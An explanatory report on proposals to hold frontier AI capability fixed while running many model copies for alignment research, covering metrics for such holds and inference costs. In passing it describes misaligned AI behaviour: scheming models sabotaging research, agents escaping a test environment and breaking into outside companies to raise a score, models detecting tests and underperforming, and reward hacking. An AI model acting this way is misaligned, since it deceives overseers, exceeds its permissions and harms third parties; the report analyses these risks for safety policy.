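# Scaling AI research labor while holding frontier model capability fixed

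## Why hold AI capability and add research labor

AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, including future systems that may outthink the people who supervise them. Many alignment researchers think they must finish a lot of work before such systems exist. Some plans would allow time for that work through a capability hold, a period in which developers agree, or governments require them, not to raise the capability of frontier AI (the most capable models at the time) above a set level. During the hold, developers would run very large numbers of copies of their existing models to do alignment research.

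### Models, copies and scaffolds

A current AI model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure that uses them to turn input into output. Training sets the weights in two stages. In pretraining, the model predicts the next piece of text over an enormous collection of writing, and a program adjusts the weights a little after each error. In post-training, developers use methods such as reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers or finished tasks, to shape what the model does and how well it does it. Running the finished model is called inference, and the computing power it uses is called inference compute.

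Running a model does not change its weights, so a developer who has trained one model can load the same weights onto more chips to run additional copies, where a copy is a running instance with its own task. The number of copies is limited by the available chips, and no copy needs its own training, whereas each new human researcher needs years of education. However, copies have the same gaps in knowledge and tend to make the same kinds of errors, and one copy has no access to another's findings unless some mechanism passes them along.

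A scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory, instructions and a way to work in steps or in teams. A bare model answers a prompt and stops, but inside a scaffold the same model can write a program, run it, read the error message, try again and hand the result to another copy. An AI system's capability therefore depends on more than its weights, and people who favor holding capability fixed disagree about which quantity to fix.

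### From Leike's proposal to an argument about timing

In March 2022, Jan Leike, then on OpenAI's alignment team, proposed in *A minimal viable product for alignment* that the field aim to build an AI system capable and aligned enough to speed up the research that will align its more capable successors. The title borrows a business term for the simplest version of a product that is good enough to use. The system would not need to surpass the best human experts, and its builders would not need to have solved alignment for every later system. Leike saw talent as the bottleneck because the field had more promising projects than people to pursue them. AI labor would let an organization make alignment progress by spending money on computing power. He also found it easier to recognize a good alignment idea than to think of one, so people might pick the best from a hundred or even a million AI-generated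 proposals.

An early reply to the post accepted much of this but warned that such delegation could fail in many ways. It rated getting good research out of early AI systems as about as important as doing alignment research directly. OpenAI built a program on the idea, which Leike discussed on the AXRP podcast in July, in *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023). A new team under Leike and Ilya Sutskever would try to solve the alignment of superintelligence (AI far beyond the best humans) within four years. It would first build a trustworthy AI that could do alignment research at a human level, then use it to work on the rest of the problem.

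Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at the AI company Anthropic, adopted Leike's term and made a more structured case for the idea. He argues that learning to build superintelligence safely may take a huge amount of difficult work, and that human researchers are slow and scarce. If AI labor speeds up capabilities research while safety research still depends on humans, there won't be enough time to do the safety work.

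Carlsmith then compares having humans work out alone how to align a superintelligence with having them first build an alignment MVP, which he defines as AI that safely does all the thinking in alignment research at or above the level of top human experts. Building the MVP is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, so anyone who could build an aligned superintelligence unaided could also build the MVP. People might also be able to build the MVP but need its help to get any further, so the MVP path may work where the humans-only path would fail. Carlsmith also expects the MVP path to be faster on the same budget, though he grants that this can be disputed.

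Carlsmith lists many ways that using AIs for alignment research could fail. The AIs may never reach expert level at this work. They may reach it but sabotage or withhold research because they are pursuing aims of their own (scheming). People may be unable to tell good output from bad. Or the AIs may do everything asked of them and still not finish, because there was too little time or because the company gave them too little compute, money and staff. Carlsmith's answer to this last failure is simply that somebody has to make the time. In a later essay on what he calls capability restraint, he adds that the amount of time available still matters when AIs do all of the alignment work. He also says that restraint has to allow the research it is meant to make time for, which a plain shutdown of AI development may not do.

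The time available for safety work depends on political will. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) suggests that strong international cooperation (Plan A) might allow ten years. If the US government alone secures a lead (Plan B), there might be one to three years. If a single leading company uses its lead over rivals for safety work (Plan C), there might be two to nine months.

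Since so little time is available for delay, Greenblatt argues for using it late. He and Thomas Larsen explain why in a draft roadmap for Plan C, which *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* summarizes. More capable AIs speed up safety research by a larger factor, so the same months of delay yield more research if they come later, and researchers then also have more powerful systems to study. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI labor makes alignment research 1.2 times as fast at one level of capability and four times as fast at a higher one. Six months of delay would then yield as much research as humans alone would do in about seven months at the lower level, or in two years at the higher one.

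Under the roadmap, which Greenblatt and Larsen call a very rough draft, a company would by default stop raising capability at about the point where its AIs, if aligned, could take over both AI development and technical safety work. Smarter AIs would add danger and perhaps little usable research, because people would have to hold back the AIs' work until they understood it well enough to trust it. Greenblatt also told the Dwarkesh Podcast that AIs matching the top human experts at AI research could start a feedback loop, in which they build smarter AIs that do the same in turn.

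All of this assumes that AIs become very useful for alignment research before they become too dangerous to use. Carlsmith supports this assumption by arguing that an AI able to take control away from people would probably also be able to do alignment research as well as the top human researchers, so somebody will probably have AIs that capable of alignment research for at least some time before a loss of control. His argument doesn't establish how long that period would last. Someone who expects AIs to become dangerous before they speed up research much should favor an earlier hold. An early hold might also build the institutions that make a second one possible.

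On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a locked testing environment and broken into at least two outside companies while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the incident forced the company to pause its model training. The incident fell far short of a general loss of control, but a workforce of such agents would need guarding from the start.

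### AI 2040: Plan A

The most detailed version of the plan, AI 2040: Plan A, came out that same month. It is a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit known for a 2025 scenario that ended badly, and Axios' *First look* (2026) reported on it on July 9. The group's *AI 2040* announcement describes it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, decisive action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Planned Obsolescence, a blog on AI risk, likens the core of the plan to an arms control deal in which the two countries regulate frontier AI jointly, so that each can take its time without fear that the other is cutting corners.

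Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, went through the plan in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a podcast interview of late July 2026. The agreement rests on four principles:

- Governments prohibit rapid jumps in capability driven by automated AI research.
- Companies publish what goes on in their frontier training centers.
- Several companies and countries reach similar levels of capability.
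- If the deal collapses, the parties destroy the computing capacity built since it began, so that nobody can restart the race from a stronger position.

Under the plan, AI capability keeps rising for some years, but more slowly. It is then held fixed from the mid-2030s, at a level above top human experts, and the hold can continue indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved.

In alignment research, developers first build strong controls, with separately trained AIs monitoring one another. They then work toward expert-level AIs that are honest and cooperative, run vast numbers of them as alignment researchers, and use the results to develop systems that people can understand more fully or even prove safe. Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers alone would finish in a decade. He finds it plausible that a billion aligned, human-level AIs thinking at a hundred times human speed would finish in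 a few years.

He offers this as a judgment, without a calculation, and he has limited confidence in the rest too. The plan puts the chance of something like it happening at 5 to 20 percent, and Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15 percent chance of total catastrophe even if it does.

### The Pacing the Frontier letter

On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier." It had more than 1,200 signatures by the next day (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*) and more than 1,300 by August 4 (Gottheimer, 2026, *STATEMENT*, a congressman's endorsement). Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reprints the full text. The signers write that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, that capability might then advance faster than people can understand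 or control it, and that competition keeps any one company or country from slowing down alone. They ask the US government to support international work on the technical and institutional means countries would need to "deliberately pace the frontier." Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist signed, and both companies endorsed the statement.

The signers ask for the means to slow down later, not for a slowdown now. Some have doubts even about that. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* quotes Danny Sawyer, a Google employee, who calls deliberate pacing extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful, but prefers a planned approach to a panicked one. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction from AI, complained instead that the wording plays down the danger.

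Pacing is also a broader idea than a capability hold, which is the strict case where the rate of progress is zero. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* uses the term to mean moderating when developers reach AIs above a specified capability level. Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* records that Dean Ball, an OpenAI employee who signed the letter, has in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate still much faster than today's. The letter contains no plan for AI labor in alignment research, but at least one signer, Drake Thomas of Anthropic, would use slower development to put "tons of effort into the automation of alignment research," among other things.

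### Labor, progress and capability creep

The value of a hold of realistic length depends first on how much extra AI labor speeds up results while capability stays fixed. The labor multiplier is the factor by which the amount of research work grows. It is easy to confuse with the progress multiplier, the factor by which results arrive faster.

A hypothetical team of ten people has a project that takes 100 days. Forty days go to coding, analysis and writing that the team can divide up, and the other sixty go to waiting for experiments and to steps that must be done in order. Adding AI labor equivalent to ninety more researchers gives a labor multiplier of 10. If the shared work divides perfectly, it takes four days instead of forty, and the project takes 64 days, a progress multiplier of about 1.6. If the AI copies duplicate so much work that ten times the labor gets only five times as much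 done, the project takes 68 days and the progress multiplier drops to about 1.5. Even unlimited labor could not raise it past 1.7 unless something also shortened the other sixty days.

Real projects will split differently between work that AI can speed up and work that it can't, and the overall speedup depends heavily on that split. *Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan*, a critique of Leike's approach, cites Soares for the worry that some necessary parts of alignment research may be very hard to speed up in calendar time, even if AI speeds up the others. Kokotajlo's hope shows how much the labor and progress multipliers can differ. A billion fast AIs would be an astronomical increase in labor, but finishing in, say, three years what would take people more than ten requires a progress multiplier of only a little over three.

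The other open question is whether anyone can use this labor without capability creep, in which AI systems become more capable during a hold even though everyone respects its formal limit. Leike himself warned in 2022 that much of empirical alignment research resembles ordinary machine learning research, so a system close to an alignment MVP might speed up general AI progress more than alignment. The AI Futures Project expects most research to mix alignment and capabilities work, which makes it hard for a regulator to allow one and forbid the other. Better scaffolds, tools and memory can make a system more capable without changing its weights, and further training justified as safety work can also increase its capabilities.

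A commenter on *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* argues that if millions or hundreds of millions of AIs reach the level of top human experts and keep working, they will produce superintelligence within a few years, long before 2040. To prevent this, Kokotajlo's group relies on restricting AI research as well as computing power. *The Scramble*, an essay on how a US president might handle such a crisis, lists as unresolved how safety research would continue during pacing and how to cap the capability gains it produces.

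## What is held constant in a capability hold

A developer can promise not to make its AI more capable, but nobody can measure capability directly, so the promise has to refer to something else. It could cover the weights, training compute, pretraining loss, a combined score on many benchmarks, the share of AI research that AIs do, or the performance of a complete system including its scaffold. OpenAI and Anthropic argued publicly about several of these in November and December 2026, and both published figures that AI companies normally keep secret to support their arguments.

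### Weights and training compute

Under the simplest rule, developers keep using the models they have and train no new ones. An inspector can check this with a checksum, a short code computed from the whole file of weights that changes if any number in the file changes. The rule still lets developers change the scaffold and the inference compute for each task. A developer could also get around it without changing the file, for example by training a small second model to pick the best of the frozen model's answers. Preventing this would require freezing every model in the system, which would also stop alignment researchers from training models to test their ideas.

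The parties would also have to agree on which weights to freeze, because a company's strongest model is often one it has not released. In November 2026, Anthropic had an internal model that scored 186.3 on the company's own capability index, while its best released model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 179.4. These figures come from *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an account of Anthropic's disclosures by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心.

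Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations in a training run. Regulators have favored it because larger runs need scarce chips and a lot of energy, which governments can track. As *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains, the size of a run also once roughly predicted how capable the resulting model would be. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use a threshold of 10^26 operations to define frontier models.

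That link between compute and capability has weakened. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, disclosed in December that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including models that advanced the frontier. 机器之心 reports that Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without ever exceeding that number, because better algorithms get more out of each operation. OpenAI could also have outperformed its earlier GPT-4.5 model with less training compute, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress.

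A cap on the size of a training run leaves algorithms and data free to improve. A developer can also move work out of the run, because the cap doesn't count computing power used for experiments or for generating synthetic training data. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) instead proposes capping the share of a company's computing power that goes to capabilities research. That cap would slow progress without holding capability at a fixed level.

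### Pachocki's proposal

Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text that it has not seen. The model reads a test text one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one) and gives a probability to each possible next token. The loss is the average of the negative logarithms of the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next:

L = −(1/N) · Σ ln p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)

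Here N is the number of tokens and xᵢ is the token in position i. A model that was always certain of the next token and always right would have a loss of zero. Perplexity is e raised to the power L, and can be read as the number of equally likely options the model is in effect choosing among at each step.

On November 22, 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers use pretraining loss as a shared yardstick. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that the many techniques of modern AI mostly harness an intelligence that comes from one simple process, pretraining. If so, loss should track general intelligence even when nobody has thought to test for a particular new skill. Loss also saturates more slowly than benchmarks do, and a developer can measure it before post-training begins.

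Pachocki supported the proposal with OpenAI's figures. Loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 when models began solving open problems in mathematics. If the logarithms are natural, the drop from 0.99 to 0.76 is equivalent to going from about 2.7 equally likely options per token to about 2.1. He expects further transformative capabilities between 0.70 and 0.68, though he doesn't know which ones. In the same range, he expects the main methods of auditing alignment to work less well and models to become more aware of being tested. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) reproduces the key passage, a request that developers agree on shared tests for such models before anyone uses them.

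In the same passage, Pachocki proposes "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements." Developers would commit not to cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. His example of such a milestone is a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. The range from 0.70 to 0.68 is worth watching. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Pachocki does not say where the first limit should be or when it should take effect.

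### How fast loss is falling

At the recent pace, OpenAI would reach that range soon. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, analyzed the losses of 13 OpenAI models on a fixed set of text from the company's own code. Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to the data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026). Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. The ratio depends on how one fits the trend, and METR later gave a range of four to ten, according to the Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026).

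OpenAI's best internal model in November had a loss of 0.732. If loss fell by 0.156 a year, it would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months. At the old rate, that would take about a year and a half. An agreement that takes half a year to negotiate would therefore come in time only at the old rate.

The new rate may not last. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, objects that OpenAI had tried and failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that the company's president described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research producing results at once. On this reading, OpenAI was catching up during the steep stretch. The measurement could also explain part of the pattern, because OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and concedes that its test set is small. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is an artifact,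 though Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts that it is. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear.

### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, answered on December 4 by publishing Anthropic's loss curve. He calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. His main objection to using it for a limit is that it doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that comes afterward. He compared OpenAI's published losses with scores on the AECI, Anthropic's in-house version of an index that combines many benchmarks:

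| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

o1 and o3 were trained with large amounts of reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering, but their loss hardly differs from GPT-4o's. A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the stronger model. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279, while their scores rose from 130 to 132.9 and then 140.5.

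Mowshowitz notes that loss barely changed between OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. If developers had agreed in 2023 not to go more than slightly below GPT-4's loss, the agreement would have stopped GPT-4.5 and very little else until 2026.

Capping pretraining loss today might halve the speed of progress. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov studied 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. He predicted each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the public index on which Anthropic based its own, from its release date and the loss of the pretrained model it was built on. At a fixed loss, scores still rose by 6.9 points a year, about 52 percent (95 percent confidence interval: 35 to 75 percent) of the 13.3 points a year by which the best open models were improving. Ivanov isn't sure that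 the result applies to the leading companies' closed models. The share of progress that would continue under a binding cap could also be higher than he estimated, because the cap would push companies to move effort from pretraining to other methods.

Kaplan also worries that developers could game the loss measurement. A developer could change how the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) declines toward the end of training, or train partly on a goal other than predicting the next token. Either change can make the measured loss worse without hurting the finished model. Larsen, Lifland and Westover give an extreme example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026). A model that gives the letter Z a probability of zero has infinite perplexity on any text containing a Z, but could still be extremely capable. They expect auditors to catch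 such crude tricks. Auditors could also briefly train the model further to bring out any ability its developer had hidden. Harder cases would arise if a company changed its training goal for legitimate reasons and its loss got worse as a side effect.

Kaplan argues that limits on pretraining could also make models less safe, because companies would put smaller base models through more reinforcement learning. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and a flaw in the rewards of one environment can teach a model to seek high scores by bad means. In an automated audit of four Claude models from the same generation, the larger models showed less misaligned behavior, with scores falling from 3.19 for the smallest, Haiku 5.5, to 2.67 for the largest, Fable 5.2. Kaplan admits that this is weak evidence, since Fable 5.2 was also the most likely of the four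 to suspect it was being tested. He also grants that models with lower loss can do more reasoning without writing it down, which makes them harder to monitor.

Larsen and his coauthors share many of these doubts but still support a loss limit as a first standard that developers could extend. Their largest reservation is that companies would keep discovering better training methods without using them, and could apply them all at once when the limit ended or somebody broke it.

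According to 机器之心, Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and have developers also track a capability index measured after post-training, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, how much AI speeds up AI research, and how involved people remain in that research. Outside evaluators working inside the companies would test unreleased models. He also takes up a suggestion by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that a company wait some days before using a newly trained model for capabilities research.

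### Why the two companies' losses cannot be compared

Fable 5.2 has a loss of 0.237 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has a loss of 0.761. These numbers don't show which model is better, because each company tests on its own data and some text is much easier to predict than other text. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's warning that only the shapes of the two models' loss curves can be compared.

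Tokenizers add a second distortion. Suppose two companies' models predict the same page equally well, with a total loss of 200 each. If one company's tokenizer cuts the page into 250 tokens and the other's cuts it into 400, their losses per token are 0.8 and 0.5. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so a naive limit on loss per token would bind Anthropic first. Dividing the total loss by characters instead of tokens removes this problem, and OpenAI employees replied that such an adjustment would not be hard.

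The same model can get different results on the same dataset. A common method slides a window of fixed length along the text and averages the losses, and *Rethinking Perplexity* (2026) found that the length of the input biases the result. An agreement would have to specify the text, the unit and the test procedure. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily make a shared dataset. It would have to stay secret, because a company that had seen it could deliberately raise or lower its score.

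### What a capability index measures

Since an index such as the ECI uses the finished model, it picks up gains from post-training. Epoch AI computes the ECI from the results of many models on many benchmarks. It assumes that each result follows one formula:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b · (C_m − D_b))

C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b measures how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. The logistic function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. With α_b equal to 1, a model whose capability matches the difficulty scores 50 percent, one that is one unit above it scores 73 percent, and one that is two units above scores 88 percent. A program then searches for the values of C, D and α that best fit all the known results. The models do not all need to have taken the same benchmarks, as long as enough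 benchmarks overlap.

The formula doesn't determine the scale's zero or unit. Adding 10 to every C and every D leaves every predicted score unchanged, and so does doubling every C and D while halving every α. Epoch therefore has to set both by convention, and when it changed its convention, GPT-5's capability score went from 2.7 to 150.

The spacing between scores has no firmer basis. Going from 50 to 73 percent counts as the same step as going from 73 to 88 percent only because the formula uses the logistic curve. A different S-shaped curve might fit the benchmark results about as well, and would keep nearly the same ranking of models while stretching some gaps and shrinking others. So there is no fact of the matter about whether GPT-4o to o1 (15.5 points) was a bigger step than Claude 3.5 to 3.7 Sonnet (10.5 points). This isn't a problem for a strict hold, because a rule that no model may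 score above 180 needs only a reliable ranking. But a rule that progress must run at half speed needs equal score gaps to represent equal gains in capability, as does Ivanov's figure of 52 percent.

Measuring capability in natural units such as time does not solve the problem. METR's time horizon for an AI is the time humans take on software tasks that the AI completes with a 50% success rate. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) studied 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AIs than tasks that take 2 minutes. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

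The choice of benchmarks also matters. The best ECI score began rising about 90 percent faster in April 2024, around the arrival of reasoning models, but an index Epoch AI built from a single benchmark, WeirdML V2, shows no acceleration. WeirdML V2 gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Scores are also noisy. Epoch AI gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of 153.99, with a confidence interval from 151.54 to 158.38, so if the limit were 155, the model could be above or below it.

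Loss and the index do not always move together. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* attributes the 2024 acceleration to OpenAI, whose loss was nearly flat that year. In 2026 OpenAI's loss fell steeply, but neither the ECI nor METR's index shows a matching break. According to Techkoll, three METR researchers hypothesize that models also differ in how well they use a longer output, for instance by reasoning in more steps, and that this raises index scores but does not lower loss.

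Kaplan considers an index harder to game than loss, since a company that wants a lower score must either make its product worse or lie about it. This argument is good for products but weaker for a model that a company keeps for its own research, because no customer would see the low score, and the company could test the model with few tools and short time limits. Test conditions already differ in Anthropic's figures, where Claude models ran with their best internal settings and OpenAI models ran with public ones.

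### Research automation and the whole system

A hold could instead limit how far AIs take over AI research, to guard against the feedback loop that Greenblatt describes. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, considers the share of model development done by AI at least as important to watch as the usual performance measures. That share is hard to measure. Anthropic reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code a day as before AI, and one of METR's informal *Notes* estimates from this that AI had plausibly made individual researchers somewhat more than twice as productive. A limit could use either number. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that the underlying skills are also getting harder to measure.

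This definition conflicts with the purpose of the hold. A limit on automation would have to exempt alignment research, which would give companies a reason to label borderline projects as alignment. If the rule instead required human involvement, a company could comply by having people approve work they had barely read.

The last option is to test the complete system, including its scaffold, and forbid any rise in what it can do. This would cover improvements that a freeze on weights allows. The limit would have to apply to one copy, or one small team, working on one task with a set budget of time and computing power. A limit on total output would also restrict the number of copies, and so forbid the extra labor that the hold is supposed to provide. Testers would have to look for better scaffolds than the developer shows them, and allow for models that recognize tests. METR's researchers find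 that recent models are getting better at telling alignment tests from capability tests, and such a model could hold back in only one kind.

Under the versions of the rules described here, a developer could do the following during a hold:

| What the hold fixes | New or further training | Better scaffolds, tools and memory | More copies | Main way around the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of all existing models | No | Yes | Yes | Training helper models that the rule doesn't cover |
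| Compute per training run | Yes, below the cap | Yes | Yes | Better algorithms; moving work out of the run |
| Pretraining loss | New base models only down to the set loss; post-training without limit | Yes | Yes | Heavier reinforcement learning; training choices that worsen loss but not the finished model |
| Capability index | Yes, while scores stay below the limit | Yes, if the tests leave them out | Yes | Testing under weak conditions; gains in skills outside the benchmarks |
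| Automation of capabilities research | Yes, with people doing enough of the work | Yes, on the same condition | Yes, for alignment research | Labeling capabilities work as alignment; token human approval |
| Whole-system performance on a fixed budget per task | Only if performance doesn't rise | Only if performance doesn't rise | Yes | Showing testers a weaker scaffold; models that hold back in tests |

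## How many copies a stock of chips can run, and how fast

All six rules in the table let developers run more copies of their models for alignment research, so during a hold the supply of AI labor depends mostly on chips. A first estimate needs only two numbers. T is the number of tokens a cluster of chips processes each second. k is the number of tokens an AI system uses to do what a human researcher does in one workday. A day has 86,400 seconds, so:

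workdays supplied per day = 86,400 × T / k

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that alignment research gets 100,000 accelerators (chips built for AI, such as NVIDIA's GPUs), and that each processes 2,000 tokens a second. T is then 200 million, and the cluster gets through about 17 trillion tokens a day. With k at 100 million, it supplies about 173,000 workdays of labor every day, though a much smaller multiple of research progress. The research firm SemiAnalysis, in *DeepSeekv4 Pro 0813 1.6T · Performance per Dollar*, puts the full cost of owning and running NVIDIA's GB300 chip at $2.31 an hour for a large cloud company, which gives a cost for each workday:

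| Tokens per workday (k) | Workdays supplied per day | Chip cost per workday |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 1,728,000 | about $3 |
| 100 million | 172,800 | about $32 |
| 1 billion | 17,280 | about $320 |

Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* used the same method in 2025. It estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5 processed about 19 trillion tokens a day, which is close to the figure in the example. But its estimate of the number of digital workers was 7 million, with a 90 percent interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. Almost all of the difference between 7 million and 173,000 comes from k.

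### What sets the token rate

To write a token, a chip has to fetch the model's weights from memory and do about two arithmetic operations with each of them. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, starts from the simplest case, one chip and short texts, where the slower of these two jobs determines the time per token:

time per token = max( p·N / B , 2·N·b / C )

N is the number of weights, p the bytes per weight, B the memory bandwidth in bytes per second and C the operations per second. The batch size, b, is the number of copies the chip serves at once. Only the second term includes b, because a chip that has fetched a weight can use it for every copy in the batch. Adding copies therefore does not slow any of them down until the two terms are equal, at b = p·C / (2B).

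NVIDIA's H100 chip can at best fetch 3.3 trillion bytes from memory and do 2 × 10^15 8-bit operations a second. Fetching a model's 70 billion one-byte weights takes 21 milliseconds, so each copy writes about 47 tokens a second. A single copy would leave the arithmetic units idle more than 99 percent of the time. A batch of about 300 copies runs at the same speed per copy and produces about 14,000 tokens a second in total. A larger batch would slow every copy without raising the total.

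Most large models now use only some of their weights for each token. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, has 1.6 trillion weights but uses 49 billion per token, which takes about 98 billion operations. An H100 running at its ideal arithmetic speed could process 20,000 tokens a second. Epoch AI assumes that chips reach 5 to 30 percent of their ideal speed when they run models, and 10 percent would give the 2,000 tokens a second in the example.

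Long contexts are a major reason for the shortfall. To write each new token, a model reads stored results for all the earlier text, called the KV cache. The copies in a batch can share a single read of the weights, but each copy's cache has to be read separately. Erdil calculates the effect for Mistral Large 2, whose weights take up 244 gigabytes. With 100,000 tokens of context, each copy must read 36 gigabytes of cache for every new token. Once the batch exceeds seven copies, reading the caches takes longer than reading the weights. DeepSeek-V3, an earlier DeepSeek model, compresses its cache to about a sixth of that size per token of context.

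The caches also have to fit in memory. In *AgentX*, Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) replayed recorded coding-agent sessions on many kinds of chips. NVIDIA's B300 has 50 percent more memory than its B200, but a B300 server held about twice as many cached tokens (43 million against 22 million) because the model's weights take up the same space on both. When a cache no longer fits, the system has to fetch it from slower memory or compute it again. For 32,000 tokens on one AMD system, fetching took about 0.32 seconds and recomputing about 2.5 seconds.

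Measured results depend heavily on the chip. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, counts how many coding agents a system can serve at a set speed. NVIDIA reports that one GB300 served 57.5 agents running DeepSeek V4 Pro, with three quarters of requests at 30 tokens a second or more, while the older H200 served 1.4. If every agent wrote 30 tokens a second without pausing, the GB300 would produce about 1,700 tokens a second and the H200 would produce 42. So 2,000 tokens a second is a fair figure for the GB300 but far too high for chips one generation older. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) explains that the H200 might do better with more tuning, since NVIDIA did not supply its configuration.

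### Why tokens per workday is so uncertain

Epoch AI estimated k in two ways. The first uses the speed of human thought, roughly 380 words a minute, which comes to about 240,000 tokens in eight hours. The second uses GPT-5's token use on software tasks that take a person an hour, which was 100,000 to 1 million tokens, or 0.8 to 8 million for a workday. *AI energy forecasts may be missing large scale inference* proposes watching whether future systems can stay between the low millions and the low tens of millions of tokens. The example's 100 million is higher than all of these figures.

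One reason for a high figure is that an agent's scaffold typically resends the whole session history to the model at each step. In the sessions that Quilici and colleagues replayed on DeepSeek V4 Pro, the median request had 88,000 tokens of input and 413 of output. With the cache, the chips don't have to recompute most of that input, often more than 95 percent of it.

The number of tokens an agent uses in a workday therefore depends on which tokens are counted. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 writes 52.8 tokens a second at standard speed, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. In eight hours without a pause, it would write 1.5 million tokens. If all its requests resembled the median one, it would also read about 320 million tokens, of which about 16 million would be uncached at a 95 percent cache rate. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* puts the best achievable cache rate for such sessions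 at a median of 99.2 percent, which would reduce the total of uncached and written tokens from about 18 million to about 4 million.

T and k have to count the same tokens, and published figures make this easy to get wrong. Total throughput in Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf Methodology* includes input from the cache. Quilici and colleagues report a setup that handled 53,000 tokens a second per chip at a cache rate of 92.4 percent, so only about 4,000 of them were new. Dividing 53,000 by a k that counts only written tokens could overstate the supply of labor more than a hundredfold.

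The running example counts new tokens, whether the model writes them or reads them for the first time. By that count, 2,000 tokens a second is a somewhat cautious estimate for a GB300. If k is 100 million, an agent needs between 6 and 25 workdays of continuous running to match one human workday, depending on the cache. If k is 10 million, it needs roughly one or two workdays.

Failed attempts are the other reason to expect a high k. If an attempt uses 20 million tokens and succeeds one time in five, each success takes 100 million tokens on average, plus whatever is needed to tell successes from failures. If the model can't do a task at all, no k is large enough, so Epoch AI applies its estimate of 7 million workers only to tasks that AIs can already perform.

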